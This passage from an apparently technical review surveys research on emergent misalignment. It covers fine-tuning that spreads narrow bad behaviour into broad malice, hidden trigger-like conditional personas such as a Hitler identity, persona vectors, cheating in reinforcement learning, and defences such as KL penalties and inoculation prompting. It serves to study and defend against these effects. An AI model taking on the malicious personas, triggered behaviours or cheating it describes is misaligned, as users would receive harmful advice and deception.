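Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher was odd but harmless. Other experiments have produced openly malicious behaviour that was absent from the training examples. Researchers fine-tune a finished assistant on one narrow kind of bad answer, then ask it about something else. Most of these experiments use supervised training on written examples, with no reward and no anchor, so they can't measure how far an anchored optimizer would go. But they do test whether strengthening one bad behaviour in a real network strengthens others too, as the worry about personas assumes.

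### From insecure code to broad misconduct

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 and published a further account in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't mention them. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give praise for Nazis, factual lies and dangerous medical advice as examples.

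The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for if it had one wish. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose these eight because they had produced interesting answers. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower rate is probably the better guide to how often such a model misbehaves.

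Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, one of secure code and one that kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither caused broad misalignment. They suggested that a legitimate request explains the code without malice on the assistant's part. A helpful teacher and a saboteur would both write a vulnerable program when asked for one, so by Bayes' rule the program is little evidence of which of them wrote it.

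Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment in the teaching control. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data and put the eight questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so when asked the questions plainly. Models trained on secure code behaved well either way, and GPT-4o showed hardly any effect (0.3%). In GPT-4.1, at least, the innocent explanation had confined the bad behaviour to a setting that resembled the training data.

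Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the main experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then had both complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". In one case, the version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about going after the person with a gun. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the versions trained on insecure code scored for the five open models that showed an effect.

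| Model | Parameters | Gap in first run | Gap in second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The gap for GPT-4o was 2.38. Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect in both runs, and larger models tended to show more of it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that alignment fell in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters after training on insecure code.

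Fine-tuning on bad advice triggers misalignment more strongly than fine-tuning on bad code. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice got worse on the same test, though that test covers harm and safety, which is fairly close to what the training data contained. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the answers to the eight questions were misaligned.

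These percentages are hard to compare across papers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Comparisons with a matched control, like those in the table, are more reliable.

### A villain inferred from harmless facts

Betley's group has also studied odd generalization, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to guess from the examples. One dataset had 90 questions with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, and each question asked for the answer in an unusual format. The dataset also included 3,000 ordinary examples that didn't ask for this format.

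Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this data. When they asked for its name in the unusual format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. In the same format, 11% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned. Without the format, it called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally.

This result is better evidence for a persona than the insecure code result. Liking Wagner harms nobody, so the model had no misconduct to imitate. It also behaved normally without the format, so it probably hadn't lost its safety training in general. The model had to combine the facts with what it had learned about Hitler in pretraining. By Bayes' rule, a few such facts can make a very rare persona the most likely speaker.

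Dubiński and colleagues also found that prompts resembling the harmful training data can trigger misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave normal answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. They also trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. That rose to 25% when they instructed it to write its answer as a Python string.

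Dubiński and colleagues describe these as conditional personas. The idea fits the equation for persona weights, in which every prompt is evidence about who is speaking.

In a further test, they tried to prevent the Hitler persona by adding an instruction to the training prompts, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the persona when they later left the instruction out. When they put it back, the models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. The persona also returned at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character. Unrelated instructions that shared only a few words with the original had a similar effect, so overlapping words are a simpler explanation than Nardo's argument that a rule against something suggests its presence.

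### Finding a persona inside the network

A network could produce all of this behaviour without representing a character, so OpenAI researchers looked for such a representation inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they began by training a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of the network. They collected these activations on pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. The autoencoder produced 2.1 million features.

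Researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad data and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. An increase alone doesn't show that a feature affects behavior, so they tested the features with steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the network's activity as it generates text. They looked for features that made the original model misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models behave better when subtracted. Ten features stood out, and the researchers read the texts that activated each one most strongly.

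The strongest feature was the "toxic persona", which responds to morally questionable characters in pretraining text. It is also active when users try to get around a chatbot's rules by telling it to play a character who has none. Adding the feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones.

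The other nine features suggest that the shift involves more than a single villainous persona. Several respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic lines in fiction, perhaps because people who write terrible advice are often joking. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. So fine-tuning seems to strengthen a mix of traits that varies with the training data.

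The researchers attribute the spread to a misaligned persona. They explain that strengthening this persona reduces the training error, because it makes the bad training answers more likely, but that the model also picks up the persona's other behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues ran a similar search in four open models and found features for manipulation, mockery and characters who ignore the rules. Adding one such feature to a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The strongest features in the other three models made between 16% and 35% of answers misaligned. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

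Strengthening good features also worked. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a misaligned Llama model's feature for claims to be an assistant, its misalignment rate fell from 23% to under 2%. Ordinary training can also reduce misalignment. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on correct answers, and 35 small training steps removed nearly all the misalignment, even when the answers were about health rather than code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that 10,000 good examples didn't completely remove it from their GPT-4o models. With the Python-string instruction, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction.

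### Do the features come from stories about villains?

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. They found descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and scornful opinion pieces. The models' own pretraining data isn't public, so these documents only indicate what kind of text might have shaped the features.

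They then fine-tuned three of the models on documents of this kind, each rewritten as an answer to a suitable question, but misaligned answers stayed below 5% and many answers became incoherent. When another language model instead used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, training on those raised the rate to 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% when the inspiration came from random documents. So the villainous content mattered, but it caused misalignment only when it took the form of an assistant's answers.

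Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role instead of creating a new one. This would explain why a model pretrained on a lot of crime fiction can still be a decent assistant. Another possibility is that something about text written by language models causes emergent misalignment, since the group knew of no case in which human-written examples had done so.

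Zhang and colleagues trained models on the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, and the models became broadly misaligned. Training on the most popular answers had the same effect, though a weaker one. A bad persona doesn't easily explain this second result, which suggests that fine-tuning on almost any data would cause some of the damage.

### Persona vectors

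Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a simpler method that starts from a description of the trait. To find a direction for "evil", researchers give a model two opposite instructions and collect its answers under each. One pair printed in *Steering at the Source* (2026) tells the model either to show malice or to be ethical and focus on human wellbeing. A second language model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The persona vector at a given layer of the network is then

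v = (average activity in the evil answers) − (average activity in the opposite answers).

To steer with it, researchers replace the activity h at that layer with

h + c · μ · v/|v|,

where μ is the typical size of the activity and c sets the strength. A positive c brings the trait out and a negative one suppresses it. The factor μ comes from Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, who needed to compare models at different stages of training. Researchers also use the vectors to monitor a model during fine-tuning and to filter out training examples that would strengthen a bad trait.

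Some researchers have begun applying the vectors during fine-tuning to prevent a trait from developing, instead of subtracting it later. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the work proposing this method didn't check whether it makes models worse at refusing harmful requests, as other kinds of steering can.

Persona vectors give the clearest evidence that harmful traits predate post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from copies of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, that its developers saved throughout pretraining. A usable "evil" vector existed after 0.22% of pretraining, when the model could barely write coherent text. That vector reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant, even though the earliest were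 only loosely aligned with the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction). Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus 8B.

Steering experiments don't measure a persona's weight, because they force a trait on the network. The result depends on how well the network can express the trait and how strongly the researchers steer. A trait that is easy to bring out by steering could still be very rare in the model's ordinary output.

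### Loss of earlier safety training

Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away the assistant training, so that the base model's behaviour returns. This rival explanation does not require a shift to a harmful persona. Giordani compared the base version of a Qwen coding model, the assistant version, and the assistant after training on insecure code. The base and insecure-code versions assigned similar probabilities to an answer in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous humans, while the assistant assigned it a much lower probability. This explanation overlaps with the persona explanation, because a return to the prior would also restore the original weight of its harmful personas. The two explanations differ on whether fine-tuning can give those personas more weight than they had in the prior.

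Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment scores had larger drops in those scores (a correlation of −0.60). This fits the erosion account, but they caution that it may reflect how sensitive those models are to fine-tuning in general.

Several other results don't fit so well. Training on secure code involves just as much fine-tuning but does far less damage. Giordani also compared the parameter changes that the same insecure code would cause when the user had asked for it and when the user had not. The changes were often unrelated or even opposed. Giordani's interpretation is that the model picks up on the intent behind the code, as the persona account also predicts.

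The OpenAI researchers tested more directly whether the misalignment comes from eroded safety training, using a version of GPT-4o that had never had any. Fine-tuning on bad advice made this version about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary one. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 7% on their misalignment test, mostly because of a few specific problems. Erosion of safety training therefore can't explain most of the increase, although the model had still learned to act as an assistant and could have lost some of that.

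Zhang and colleagues found only weak correlations between base and fine-tuned models, about 0.3 for a question's average score and 0.2 for how much its answers varied. This is also evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply returns a model to its base behavior. They reason that if the prior alone determined the result, each question would score nearly the same whichever bad dataset was used to fine-tune the same assistant, which did not happen.

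Even those weak correlations may overstate the influence of the prior, because some questions might draw harmful answers from any model. To help settle this, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the fine-tuned models with a base model from another family. They could, however, predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores, for both base models and assistants, from a model's internal activity on each question before the bad training. How a model represents a question therefore seems to matter more than how the base model answers it.

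### Why learn something so general?

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could reduce its training error by learning only to write insecure code, but it often becomes misaligned more generally. Using measures of efficiency and stability, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a generally misaligned solution is much easier to reach than one confined to the training task. Their explanation is compatible with the persona account, which answers a different question. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) combines the two, arguing that training shifts the model along an "evil" direction because that is more efficient than learning the narrow task from scratch. The direction comes from pretraining, so on this view the model's prior makes the general solution easier to learn.

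Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate during training in several ways. They found no run that learned the bad financial advice equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein had more success with insecure code by stopping training early. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, they could avoid misalignment and keep at least 90% of the task. This never worked with medical advice, because misalignment appeared well before the model had learned the task.

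Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between how often a model gives unsafe advice in the field it was trained on and how often it does so in other fields. They trained five models on unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and tested them in others, such as home repairs. They converted each rate of unsafe advice to a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. On this scale, the results for each pair of fields fell close to a straight line, and roughly the same line fitted different model families. With a slope of 0.5, for example, unsafe repair advice might rise from 16% to 31% when unsafe medical advice rises from 50% to 84%.

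Common ways of restraining fine-tuning, such as training fewer parameters or keeping them small, hardly changed the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the behaviour it was trained on. Training only the last few layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice, but the choice of layers made no difference for excessive flattery. Flattery was also about as frequent in other fields as in the one used for training, so it behaves much more like a single trait than unsafe advice does.

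The models may share these lines because they learned from similar text, but nobody has tested this. The lines also fit the models used to draw them better than they predict a new model. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted lines to four models and used them to predict the fifth, the predictions typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in flattery.

### Similarity instead of a change of character

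Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, and reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. Using the model's internal activity before the bad training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. Closer prompts drew more evil answers after the training, and the correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told a model to be evil, distance made no difference.

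The correlation of −0.73 isn't directly comparable to the much weaker ones Zhang and colleagues found. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which smooths out differences between individual prompts, and they reported the layer where the relationship was strongest.

Other fine-tuning experiments are harder to explain if every dataset brings out the same harmful persona. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when the same content was presented as code instead of advice. If the persona were the same, different datasets should also have strengthened similar directions in the model. In one model, the direction strengthened by bad medical advice was very similar to the one for bad financial advice (0.77) but unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

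A calculation with Bayes' rule also suggests that the switch to a malicious persona is incomplete. Suppose malicious programmers start with a weight of one in a thousand and are only twice as likely as others to write each insecure program. Ten programs raise their weight to about 50%, and twenty raise it to 99.9%. After 6,000, an ideal predictor choosing between these two groups would predict malicious answers to every question, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time on the questions fixed in advance. Either the model also put weight on narrower explanations, such as someone who writes bad code but is otherwise decent, or training departs far from Bayes' rule.

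These results are still consistent with a weaker persona account, in which training strengthens several harmful traits that the model learned in pretraining, mostly in situations that resemble the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues describe conditional personas in a similar way, and the persona selection model also allows the assistant's character to depend on the conversation. Similarity to the training examples alone doesn't explain why training on harmless facts about Hitler led to misaligned answers.

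### What carries over to anchored optimization

Supervised training can raise the probability of answers the model would almost never have written, because someone else supplies them, whereas an anchored optimizer can only reweight what the anchor already produces. Dubiński and colleagues tested part of this difference by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer wrongly. When another model had written the training answers, repeating that instruction later made 21.6% of GPT-4.1's responses to the eight standard questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, 11.6% of its responses were misaligned, and similar or opposite instructions no longer caused any misalignment. In a second model, Qwen3-32B, the source of the training answers made little difference.

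The OpenAI researchers' reinforcement learning experiments are the closest to anchored optimization. The researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for writing insecure code or giving wrong advice about health, law or car repairs. The model became broadly misaligned, and its private reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

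The starting model also mattered more than it had in supervised training. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour has more influence when it writes its own training answers. This is consistent with the formula for a KL penalty, in which a persona's final weight is proportional to its starting weight. The researchers deliberately designed their graders to reward bad answers, so the experiments don't show how often an ordinary flawed reward would cause misalignment.

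A KL budget wouldn't necessarily prevent persona shifts as large as those in these experiments. Raising a harmful persona's share of answers from 0.1% to 20% requires a KL divergence of at most 0.9 nats per answer, and raising it to 6% requires at most 0.2. The budget for Cohen and colleagues' teacher was 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Fine-tuning on bad data also changes much besides the persona, so the full divergence would be larger.

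The ideal KL-penalized solution treats each prompt separately, but real networks don't, and the experiments also show how much this matters. For example, training on code changed what a model said it would do with a wish. The formulas for an ideal optimizer can therefore be correct for the training prompts and still fail to predict harm on other prompts.

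## Does a penalty for leaving the starting model prevent persona shifts?

Developers compute a KL penalty on particular prompts, but a persona shift can show up on any prompt. We can't work out from the formula whether penalizing change on medical questions also protects answers about wishes or money, because that depends on how the network generalizes. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this by adding a penalty to the kind of fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. The defense is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, where a customer could bring out a harmful persona by accident.

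### Harmful training data with a KL penalty

The researchers used two finished assistants, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on one of four datasets: insecure code, or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples and minimized

loss = surprise at the training answers + λ · D(π‖P).

Surprise is the average negative log-probability of the words in the training answers, π is the model being trained, and P is the original assistant. Ordinary fine-tuning has λ = 0, and the main experiments used λ = 0.1. The penalty here applies to the training answers, whereas in reinforcement learning it applies to text the model writes itself.

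The researchers then asked each of the eight standard questions in three formats, along with 30 unseen questions from the training field. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was misaligned and whether it was coherent. The table compares the penalty with several other defences, using averages over the four datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Defence during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training field | Incoherent answers, general questions |
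|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on changes in internal activity | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering with an "evil" vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% ordinary answers, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% ordinary answers, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty reduced broad misalignment by at least 90% on every dataset. In the larger model, the average rate fell from 30.3% to 2.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the effect is large and consistent across datasets.

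The penalty also made the model learn less of what the data taught. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, because a good defence would stop the spread without stopping the model from learning the narrow task. Their results for different penalties on the medical data show this trade-off.

| λ | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
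| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

At λ = 0.03, the penalty halved broad misalignment without changing how common harmful medical advice was, so it did more than slow training. This selective effect was clearer for insecure code, where the same penalty cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and barely changed narrow misalignment. By contrast, Mukherjee and colleagues found that other restraints on fine-tuning reduced the spread of misalignment mainly by making the model learn less.

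A simple mixture of personas would have led us to expect less protection. Suppose a harmful persona with weight w would write all the training answers, and nobody else would. Raising its weight to x reduces the surprise but adds to the divergence, and the loss is lowest when

ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln(w/(1 − w)) + 1/(λx).

For w = 0.001, this gives a final weight of 97% at λ = 0.1, 49% at λ = 0.3 and 18% at λ = 1. The measured shifts were much smaller, possibly because the persona was far rarer than one in a thousand, since the anchor was an assistant with safety training. The models also saw each example only once, so they may not have come close to the ideal solution.

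### The effect on harmless tasks

A KL penalty restricts unusual behaviour whether or not it is harmful. To measure this side effect, Kaczér and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems in which the operators had swapped meanings. In one version, "+" meant multiplication and "×" meant addition, so 4 + 2 was 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three swapped versions from about zero to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, although the model did learn the version with normal operators.

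The penalty did no such damage on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got no answers exactly right, compared with 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. This is probably because the Faroese answers came from a passage in the prompt, so the right words were already fairly probable, whereas the swapped operators required answers that the original model considered very unlikely. Kaczér and colleagues do not establish how often real tasks resemble the arithmetic.

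The other defences all let the model learn both tasks. But one of them, the penalty on changes in internal activity, had failed to reduce misalignment. It made almost no difference at any of the five strengths tested, so it may have been too weak.

### Why does the penalty protect only where it is measured?

KL divergence is an average over the prompts that developers include. Suppose they compute it on a broad sample of conversations, one in 10,000 of which mentions fishing. Raising a harmful persona from 0.1% to near certainty in those conversations adds 6.9 nats to the divergence in each one, but only 0.0007 nats to the average. If no conversation in the sample mentions fishing, the change adds nothing. The penalty can then protect fishing conversations only through parameters the network also uses for the sampled ones, and that protection may not carry over.

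The fishing example is plausible, since Dubiński and colleagues found that fishing questions could trigger misalignment in a model trained on poisonous fish recipes. They didn't test KL penalties, so we don't know whether a penalized model would have similar triggers, which the standard questions wouldn't reveal.

The protection also depends on keeping the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but that it returned after very little further training without the penalty. General misalignment is still the easier solution for the model to learn, so a customer who later fine-tunes the model without a penalty could undo the protection.

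### Supplying the bad trait during training

Inoculation prompting and preventive steering instead bring out the bad trait during training, then remove whatever brought it out. Inoculation prompting uses an instruction, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", while preventive steering adds a persona vector to the network's activations.

Bayes' rule suggests why an instruction could help. If a harmful persona has a weight of 0.001, raising that weight to 1 reduces the surprisal of its answers by 6.9 nats. If the instruction has already raised the weight to 0.9, the remaining increase reduces surprisal by only 0.1 nats. Training on the bad answers then creates little pressure to change the persona that appears without the instruction.

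In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues found that the "malicious, evil" instruction nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 on three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One of the datasets contained only unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The effect depended on wording, since an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one without that detail did not. A separate paper with the same main title, by Wichers and colleagues, found that instructions protect better if they bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training.

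The penalty was less reliable in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. It reduced broad misalignment by about 39% in the smaller Qwen model and 85% in the larger one. Preventive steering worked better in both models but also blocked much of the learning on the narrow task.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared inoculation and steering using training data in which every answer was both evil and in capital letters. A selective defence would block the evil and let the model learn the capitals. At settings where the model still learned about half of the capitalisation, inoculation reduced its evil score from 91.9 to 31.5 out of 100, and steering reduced it to 37.5. Stronger settings blocked nearly all the evil but also the capitals. So these methods tend to suppress harmless learning along with harmful learning, much as the KL penalty does.

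Ordinary training on evil answers pushes the network's activity further along the evil direction. Grant and colleagues also found that steering reverses this push, whereas inoculation nearly eliminates it. This may help explain why steering can weaken a trait that a model already has. When they continued training a model that was already evil, steering left its score 61 points lower than undefended training did, while inoculation made a difference of less than one point.

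Steering can also affect other safety behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* tested vectors for flattery and for making things up on three models. In one Qwen model, the vector for making things up reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 72% to 4%. The flattery vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In a larger Qwen model, it raised compliance with unsafe requests on one test from 42% to 59% but improved results on a different safety test. General knowledge scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both vectors' effects on safety.

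After inoculation, other instructions can still easily bring out the persona. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tried other instructions. Telling the model to be "maximally truth-seeking" produced misaligned answers, although the same words had no such effect on the original model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a further stage of training to address this problem, which restores the inoculation instruction and teaches the model to answer as it would without it. This covers a trigger the developer already knows about, but other triggers may be hard to guess.

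### Mixing in ordinary answers

Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by adding ordinary helpful answers to the harmful training data. Even a random selection making up 5% of the data greatly reduced broad misalignment, and the model still learned the narrow task. But larger random selections made more answers incoherent.

They therefore looked for answers that an aligned model finds likely and misaligned models find surprising. For each candidate, they calculated

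(L_bad − L_good) / (L_good + ε),

where L_bad is the average surprise per word for several misaligned models, L_good is the same for the aligned model, and ε is a small constant that keeps the ratio stable. They trained the misaligned models on fields other than the one they were defending. They chose the candidates with the highest scores and left out refusals, which had made the model less coherent.

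The selection makes sense in terms of personas because the score picks out answers that a harmful persona would probably not have given, and only those answers lower that persona's weight.

A 5% share wasn't always enough. In the larger model, it left 4.5% of general answers misaligned, compared with 0.3% for a 50% share. Another problem is that Dubiński and colleagues' triggers worked on models trained on such mixtures.

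In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Experiments that mix good and bad answers therefore need the two kinds to be similar in length.

### Which defences work with reinforcement learning?

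Kaczér and colleagues also tried the defences in reinforcement learning, rewarding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant for solving school mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, each tested on 100 problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 90.7% |
| With KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| With KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
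| With KL penalty, β = 1 | 61.3% |
| With weak "evil" steering | 66.0% |
| With strong "evil" steering | 38.3% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| With 5% ordinary answers | 91.3% |

Preventive steering failed badly. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its own answers while the steering vector distorts its activity, so it may produce too few correct ones to learn from. Supervised training avoids this problem because the answers are supplied. The strongest KL penalty also left the model worse than before training, while inoculation and ordinary answers did no harm.

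But the experiment rewarded correct mathematics, so it measured only whether the defences interfere with learning. To test whether a KL penalty prevents a persona shift, researchers would have to reward something that a harmful persona does well, vary the penalty and then question the model on other subjects.

There is some similar evidence for inoculation. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning by telling models that cheating was allowed, according to Dubiński and colleagues, who suggest that this worked well partly because the models wrote their own answers and reasoned before answering. In Dubiński and colleagues' own supervised experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training data lowered misalignment under the original instruction from 6.3% to 3.1%. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary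 safety training on models that had learned to cheat. It removed misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. As with the KL penalty, safety training gave weaker protection outside the situations it covered.

### What changes if the anchor is a base model?

Kaczér and colleagues anchored their models to assistants that already behaved well. Only about 0.1% of the original 7-billion-parameter model's general answers were misaligned, so penalizing departures from that model helped preserve its safety training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that developers almost always use a supervised fine-tuned model as the anchor, and argues that the field has neglected the choice of anchor.

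A base model probably gives harmful personas more weight, so strengthening them incurs a smaller penalty. With λ = 0.3, the formula for the penalized loss gives a final weight of 26% for a persona that starts at one in a million and 64% for one that starts at 1%. These starting weights are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Anchoring to a base model wouldn't prevent developers from removing a harmful persona, since eliminating one with a weight of 1% adds a penalty of only 0.01 nats. But the penalty would do little to help them, because leaving the persona at 1% adds no penalty. If they measured the divergence in the opposite direction, D(P‖π), the penalty for complete removal would be infinite, because the model would give zero probability to some text the base model might write.

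A penalty for leaving the base model would make it harder to add good behaviour that is rare in that model. Suppose a base model refuses 5% of dangerous requests and developers want the assistant to refuse 99%. That change is a divergence of about 2.9 nats per request, so a strong penalty would push the assistant back towards complying. If the starting model is an assistant that already refuses, the same penalty helps preserve the refusals.

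Existing experiments give little evidence of how large these effects are. Cohen and colleagues anchored their silent teacher to a base model, but they weren't looking for harmful personas. The weak correlations that Zhang and colleagues found suggest that a base model's answers poorly predict where problems would appear. In OpenAI's experiments with o3-mini, the version without safety training became more misaligned, which gives some reason to expect less protection from an anchor that also lacks safety training.

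## Can changing the pretraining text make the prior safer?

A base model is a risky anchor because it has had no safety training, so some researchers try to make harmful personas rarer before any optimization begins by changing its pretraining text. Developers can remove text about hostile AIs or deceit, or add text about well-behaved AIs. They can also label good and bad conduct in the text, so that the model learns from both and they can later ask for the good kind.

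### What would a rarer persona buy?

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a safety classifier over 500 billion tokens of pretraining text, and it rated documents containing 5.5% of the tokens as harmful. That figure doesn't measure the weight of harmful personas, since an honest historian can write a long account of a fraud. But suppose, for illustration, that a harmful persona had a weight w of 5%. The table shows how cleaner data and stricter selection change w/q, the ceiling on that persona's share of a quantilizer's outputs.

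| Persona weight w | q | Highest possible share, w/q |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.05% | 0.01 | 5% |

A tenfold cut in the persona's weight is a gain as long as q stays fixed. But developers who want better results can cancel this gain by keeping the best of about a hundred drafts instead of the best of ten.

If a KL budget limits optimization, removing even 99.9% of a persona's weight from the prior adds only 6.9 nats to the KL divergence needed to make that persona certain. Deleting 90% of the text about a kind of character also won't necessarily make it ten times rarer, because a network can piece the character together from the remaining text. Only experiments can show how much deleting text changes the persona's weight.

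### Removing and adding text about AI

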